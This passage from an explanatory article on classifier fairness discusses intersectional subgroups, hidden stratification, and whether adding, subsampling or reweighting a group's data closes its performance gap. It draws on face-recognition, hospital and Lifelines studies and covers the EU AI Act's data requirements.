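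Better tests can recover some of this lost power. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines the procedure with a test that doesn't assume a particular distribution of errors. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds in simulations that a related test detects more real violations than an ordinary t-test, especially when the data are skewed.

### Balanced attributes, missing combinations

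Training data can hide gaps at intersections, just as an audit can. If half of a dataset is lighter-skinned women and the other half is darker-skinned men, it is 50% female and 50% darker-skinned but includes no darker-skinned women. The dataset would look balanced if its developer reported only those two percentages.

In the two benchmarks that Buolamwini counted, by contrast, darker-skinned women were scarce mainly because there were few darker-skinned people, and in IJB-A also because there were few women. If sex and skin type were unrelated, darker-skinned women would make up 7.2% of Adience and 5.0% of IJB-A, close to their actual shares of 7.4% and 4.4%.

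A group's intersectional share may predict performance better than its single-attribute shares, depending on what a model can learn from related groups. If the model can learn all it needs to classify darker-skinned women from lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, adding darker-skinned women to the training data will help little. A direct test would keep women at half of the training data and darker-skinned people at half, and vary only the share of darker-skinned women, from 0 to 50%. The single-attribute shares could then not explain any change in accuracy on darker-skinned women.

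Across the Adience classifier's four subgroups, error rates have a correlation of about −0.5 with the subgroup's share of the data and about −0.6 with the share for its skin type alone. Four subgroups are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results provide no evidence that the intersectional share is the better predictor.

Stronger evidence comes from cases where one of the two attributes is also the label. For example, if a gender classifier's training data has no darker-skinned women, every darker face in it belongs to a man. In their study of subgroup choice, Alloula and colleagues built a similar training set from chest X-rays. Half of the images showed fluid around the lungs and half showed a pacemaker, but 87.5% showed both or neither. The classifier was 89.8% accurate on new images with the same mix and 65.9% accurate when all the combinations were equally common.

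Balancing pacemakers alone could not have helped, because they already appeared in exactly half of the images. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid did improve performance. In this experiment, the share of each combination mattered, and looking at the share of each attribute separately hid the problem. But the problem came from a misleading link between the pacemaker and the diagnosis, so the result may not apply to two attributes that are both unrelated to the label, such as race and sex in a test for lung disease.

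Developers also have to decide which combinations to treat separately. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang (2022) summarises experiments on five US census datasets. She recommends making this decision using both knowledge of the subject and tests on the data, because a model may do better if it treats two similar groups as one. She also suggests that training for small groups could use information from groups that share part of their identity, much as structured regression does in evaluation.

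### Subgroups nobody labelled

The data may have no label for the subgroup on which a classifier performs worst. Researchers call this hidden stratification. Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung in 95% of patients who already have a chest drain and 50% of those who don't. If 80% of the cases have drains, its overall detection rate is 86%. Unless someone has recorded which patients have drains, nobody can see that the model misses half of those without one, who most need a diagnosis.

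An unlabelled subgroup can also cause what looks like a gap between labelled ones. Weng and colleagues found gaps between men and women in chest X-ray diagnosis that neither the sex ratio nor breast tissue fully explained. According to Alloula and colleagues, later work found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires were not equally common in men and women, and that the model was using these objects as signs of disease. Once the researchers balanced the test images for them, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

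Alloula and colleagues reproduced this problem in four datasets of images and text. In the X-rays, the link between pacemakers and fluid held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, so a model that relied on it would be more accurate on the first. They then applied methods that give some groups more weight in training, and varied which groups the methods used. The table gives averages over the four datasets and two methods. The "second attribute" is sex in the X-rays and something else in the other datasets, such as whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

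| Groups used to adjust the training | Accuracy on the worse-served side of the second attribute | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| All three combined | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Adjusting for the attribute that showed the gap didn't close it. The slight worsening in the table is within the variation between runs, but grouping by this attribute lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Adjusting for the combinations that caused the problem raised accuracy by about seven points and halved the gap. However, four fifths of the images that broke the misleading link came from one group of the second attribute, so giving those images more weight created a new imbalance. Including that attribute in the adjustment therefore helped a little more.

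Splitting the useful groups in two made no significant difference, and the methods still beat ordinary training when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. A developer who is unsure which attribute is responsible therefore risks little by using detailed categories, as long as they include that attribute. Broad categories can hide large differences in performance. Alloula and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues, who found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

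Some methods search for unlabelled subgroups by grouping examples that a model represents similarly or by giving more weight to examples it gets wrong. Many still need group labels to choose settings or which version of a model to keep. Alloula and colleagues tried a method that trains without group labels, but its success depended on which groups they used to select the final model.

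## When does collecting more data from a group close its gap?

When an audit finds that a classifier works badly for a group, the usual advice is to collect more data. Developers can do this in several ways, which affect the group's share of the data and its number of examples differently. Suppose a developer has 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the classifier works worse for B.

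| Action | Examples from B | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 1,000 | 10% |
| Collect 10,000 more in the same proportions | 2,000 | 10% |
| Collect 1,000 more from B | 2,000 | 18% |
| Add another hospital's 10,000 examples, 3,000 of them from B | 4,000 | 20% |
| Discard 8,000 of A's examples | 1,000 | 50% |
| Give each of B's examples nine times the weight | 1,000 | 10%, but half of the total weight |

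Enlarging the dataset in the same proportions usually lowers both groups' errors, but it doesn't remove any difference between the lowest errors the groups can reach. The gap can even grow. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) cites earlier work on US census data in which overall accuracy improved with more data while differences between groups grew.

### Adding one racial group's faces

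After Gender Shades, companies said they had collected more faces of the people their software served badly, but they made too many other changes for outsiders to isolate the effect of the new data. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated this kind of collection in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*. They trained a network on people from a single racial group, added people from one chosen group in steps, and retrained it each time. They used three datasets and three network designs, and measured the AUC for deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

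Every addition of new faces raised the AUC for every group, whichever group the faces came from. The team removed no photographs, so no group's AUC fell.

The best group to add depended on the dataset. In VMER, each group gained most from its own faces. In BUPT, the largest of the three datasets, adding African or Caucasian faces improved results on Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. Gwilliam and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BUPT and suspected that differences in framing contributed to it. Hong and colleagues controlled for how much of the picture each face filled, and the pattern remained.

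In BUPT, adding African faces narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, because African faces had the lowest AUC to begin with. Adding Caucasian faces widened the gap, because they had the highest. The gap widened even when the original training set had no Caucasian faces, so including a missing group made the results less equal.

In all three datasets, the group with the lowest AUC gained the most from its own data. That group did not always have the smallest share of the data, so a developer using this result has to measure each group's performance before deciding whose data to collect. Hong and colleagues also found that in two of the datasets, the advantage of a group's own data over other groups' data shrank as the original training set grew. Commercial systems start with far larger and more mixed datasets, so the advantage could be smaller still for them.

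It also matters which members of a group a developer adds. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) describes face recognition models trained on half of the people in an ethnic group, either the most or the least representative half. For African faces, training on the more representative half gave results nearly three percentage points better. For certain groups, some models trained on half of the people beat a model trained on everyone.

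A gap can narrow without anyone being better off. In the face detection experiment in *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), removing women's faces from the training data narrowed the gap between women and men but made the software worse at finding women's faces. Removing men's faces widened the gap. Both results would make sense if the software was better at finding women's faces to begin with.

### Adding another hospital

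Medical datasets usually grow one hospital at a time, and each new hospital has its own equipment, practices and mix of illnesses. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of adding hospitals by training models to predict which intensive care patients would die, using 1,500 stays from each of 12 US hospitals. Adding hospital 443's patients to a hospital's own training data raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

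More examples make a model's estimates more precise, but they can also make the training data less like the patients the model will serve. As a simplified illustration, the paper treats the distance between the training data and those patients as a weighted average:

distance = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂,

where n₁ of the n examples come from the original source, at distance d₁, and the rest come from the new source, at distance d₂. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 examples at a distance of 0.1 and adds 4,500 at a distance of 0.5. The training set is four times as large, but its distance has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. Real distance measures don't combine this neatly, though Shen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently different source increases the distance for a broad family of them. A greater distance raises a limit on the error and does not guarantee a higher error, so the larger dataset may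 still win.

One way to choose a source in advance is to train a simple classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. The hospitals are similar if it gives the new hospital's patients a probability near 0.5 of coming from that hospital, and different if the probability is near 1. This score had a useful but weak correlation (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. Differences in the hospitals' age, race and sex make-up did not significantly predict performance, so a hospital with the right demographic mix can still be a poor source.

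At hospital 199, a model trained only on local patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. (The paper's text attributes both figures to the least similar hospitals, an evident slip.)

The effects on patient groups were erratic. The table shows the accuracy for the worst-served group, and the gap between it and the best-served group, before and after adding data from the three most similar hospitals.

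| Hospital | Worst-served group: before | After | Gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 58% | 83% | 33 points | 5 points |
| 199 | 75% | 50% | 20 points | 45 points |

At hospital 199, the pooled AUC improved while the worst-served group's accuracy fell by 25 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain this, since each test set had only 400 patients, so these figures are weak evidence that new sources help or harm particular groups. Two of the same researchers later found, in work with Tan, that similarity between hospitals did not predict the change in a group's accuracy.

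### Why throwing data away can help

A developer who can't collect more data can still change the balance of the existing data. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from small groups more often during training.

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training and with group DRO, a more complicated method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest error. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group. Each group is a combination of an attribute and a label, such as "blond man".

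| Method | Celebrity photographs | Birds | Sentence pairs | Online comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Subsampling by label only | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |

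Subsampling the celebrity photographs leaves 1,387 of each combination of sex and hair colour, or about 3% of the original 162,770. The number of blond men stays the same, while their share rises from 0.9% to 25%. The scaling formula of Rolf and colleagues would predict worse results for blond men, because the dataset is smaller and has no more examples of them. But the formula doesn't account for the shortcut of predicting hair colour from sex, which subsampling removes. Men's overall share rises only from 42% to 50%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a demographic group's share.

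Subsampling by label alone can backfire, because a developer who discards non-toxic comments at random may discard most of a rare group. Subsampling by group also did little for the sentence pairs, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. The classifier can take a shortcut there by relying on negations such as "never", which appear in only 7% of the pairs. Removing that shortcut by subsampling means discarding over 95% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues think this loss cancelled out the benefit.

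Reweighting and subsampling can produce different classifiers, though they seem equivalent. When a straight boundary can separate two classes perfectly, training a standard linear classifier for a long time leads to the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Only the examples closest to the boundary determine its position, so giving some examples more weight doesn't change the final boundary. Discarding examples can remove the closest ones and move it. Consistent with this, when Idrissi and colleagues removed restraints on training, such as stopping early, the worst-served group lost 12 points with reweighting and only 1.5 with subsampling.

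Chaudhuri and colleagues use this geometry to explain why discarding data can help. Suppose a classifier uses one number, which averages −4 in the large class and 4 in the small one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The widest-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest example of the large class and the lowest example of the small class. Among 10,000 examples from the large class, the highest will typically be about 3.85 above average, at −0.15. Among 100 from the small class, the lowest will be about 2.51 below average, at 1.49. This puts the boundary at 0.67, closer to the small class, and raises that class's error rate to about 14 times what it would be with the boundary at zero. Keeping only 100 examples of each class brings the boundary back to about zero.

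The cause is the large class's outliers, which become more extreme as the class grows. If the values were instead equally likely anywhere between fixed limits, 10,000 examples would extend hardly further than 100 examples, and discarding data would not help. When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the outliers tilt the boundary towards a misleading feature rather than moving it sideways. The theory covers only linear classifiers on perfectly separable data, so it is a possible but unestablished explanation for what happens in neural networks.

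Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on subsampled data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% for the birds and from 36% to 83% for the celebrity photographs. Idrissi and colleagues found gains of only four to six points, mainly because ordinary training did much better in their experiments. They had selected even their ordinary models by worst-group accuracy, so better model selection may provide part of the benefit that developers attribute to balancing.

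Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines these methods. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that balancing by group still consistently improves worst-group accuracy, but that repeating or upweighting scarce examples can make that accuracy collapse. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reweights individual examples. On average, it scores one point higher than the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

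Group labels are expensive, so other researchers try to guess the groups. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing on guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the larger groups lost one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many examples as belonged to the rare groups, but giving extra weight to an ordinary example does little harm. This result comes from a single run on one dataset.

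### Two plots for deciding whether to collect

Latent separation can suggest which groups' shares matter, but a developer can also test this directly. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, propose two plots. Their "representation association plot" shows whether a group's share matters when the amount of data is fixed:

1. Take equal numbers from the two groups, with the same disease rate in each.
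2. Divide this data into parts, and hold out a different part for testing in each round.
3. Build training sets of the same size from the remaining data, with one group's share running from 0% to 100%. Keep the disease rate constant.
4. Train a model on each set, and plot its performance on each group separately and on a test set with the original mix.

The team repeats the procedure 20 times with different random samples. Flat lines that overlap mean the groups fare equally well and their share of the data doesn't matter. Flat lines at different heights mean there is a gap that share doesn't explain. Sloping lines mean share affects performance.

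The "representation expansion plot" then shows what additional data would do:

1. Separate the data by group.
2. Hold out a part of each group for testing, keeping its natural disease rate.
3. Build training sets from every combination of, say, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of each group's remaining data.
4. Train a model on each combination, and plot its performance on one group as a surface above the two amounts of data.

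If the classifier's performance on women improves with more data from either sex, the developer can collect either. If it improves only with more data from women, the developer should collect that. If it worsens as men's data increases, women may need a separate model.

Vethman and colleagues tried both plots on Lifelines, a health study of 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands. Their models used roughly 140 facts about each person to predict who would develop diabetes or cardiovascular disease several years later.

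For cardiovascular disease, the AUC for each age group depended on its share of the training data. The AUC for people over 50 rose until they made up about half of the data and then levelled off. The AUC for younger people fell only once their share dropped below about 40%. When the data was split by sex or by education, the AUC for each group stayed about the same whatever its share, and the gap between groups remained, so more data from the worse-served group would probably not have closed either gap. For diabetes, share had no clear effect for any of the three attributes, although the AUC was about 0.96 for younger people and about 0.94 for older people.

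In the expansion plots for cardiovascular disease, which data helped each age group depended on the model. With boosted decision trees, each age group benefited mainly from its own data. With logistic regression, younger people benefited from everyone's data, but adding their data made predictions worse for older people. A finding that a group needs more data may therefore not hold for a different model trained on the same dataset.

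### One gap that data would narrow and one that it would not

Suppose a company's software detects an eye disease in photographs, with an AUC of 0.92 for most patients. It does worse for people over 80 and for people whose clinic uses an old camera. The company has 2,000 training photographs from each of these groups and 20,000 from other patients. The invented figures below give the AUC for each group.

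| Training data | Over-80s | Old camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 photographs, 10% from the group | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 photographs, 50% from the group | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 photographs, 90% from the group | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 20,000 from others and 500 from the group | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 from others and 1,000 from the group | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 from others and 2,000 from the group | 0.88 | 0.84 |

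The top three rows are points on the association plot, and the bottom three are on the expansion plot. The AUC for the over-80s rises with their share, and the last two doublings of their photographs raised it by 0.04 and 0.03. If the gains keep shrinking at that pace, another 2,000 photographs would add about 0.02 and close half of the remaining gap.

Neither the share nor the number of photographs from the old camera makes any difference. Photographs from other clinics helped a little, but the gap is still 0.08. The company should check the photographs and diagnoses it has before it pays for more. If the photographs are blurred, a new camera might close the gap, but another 20,000 blurred photographs would not.

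The plots would not reveal cases that doctors at the old-camera clinic regularly miss, because the test labels would contain the same mistakes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people the system will be used on. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data.

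These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 10 sets no minimum share for any group and doesn't specify whether "representative" means matching the population or having enough examples to learn from. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave how to find and reduce bias in practice "completely undefined". If share predicts performance poorly, a company could match the population exactly and still sell a classifier that works poorly for one group. A skewed dataset might also produce no gap to fix.

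The wording does allow a better test. Because the data must suit the system's purpose, a developer could defend a dataset by showing how well the classifier works for each group, not just by counting people. The requirement to limit errors also matters, since Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels widened gaps more than leaving people out did. They propose documenting each dataset with three measurements: the difference between the groups' shares, a warning sign for biased labels, and how easily a model can guess a person's group. But they offer no thresholds, so the measurements can't yet settle whether a dataset complies.

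### The costs of collecting and the risk of neglect

Collecting data from a small group takes money and time, and it can harm the people it is meant to help. Hong and colleagues warn that collecting more face images from a marginalised group can violate its members' privacy and consent, and can improve software that others use to watch them. If more data would barely change the group's accuracy, collecting it is hard to justify. Vethman and colleagues make the more basic objection that work on representation can distract from asking whether the group benefits from the system at all.

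Companies could use evidence that balance often matters little to justify not paying for inclusion. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as a blanket excuse for neglecting it. They recommend prioritising testing over training when well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups is scarce. Suppose a developer has 600 examples from a group on which the classifier is about 80% accurate. If 540 go into training, the 60 left for testing give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing on all 600 cuts it to about 3. Using them all for testing makes sense when the group's share has little effect on performance, but not when the training data would otherwise include almost nobody from the group.

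A developer can't tell which situation applies without some data from the group. In Lifelines, only 1.3% of participants were migrants from non-Western countries, compared with 3.2% of people in the region and nearly 15% of the Dutch population. Vethman and colleagues had too few of these migrants to draw either plot, so they couldn't tell whether the models worked worse for this group or whether more data would help.
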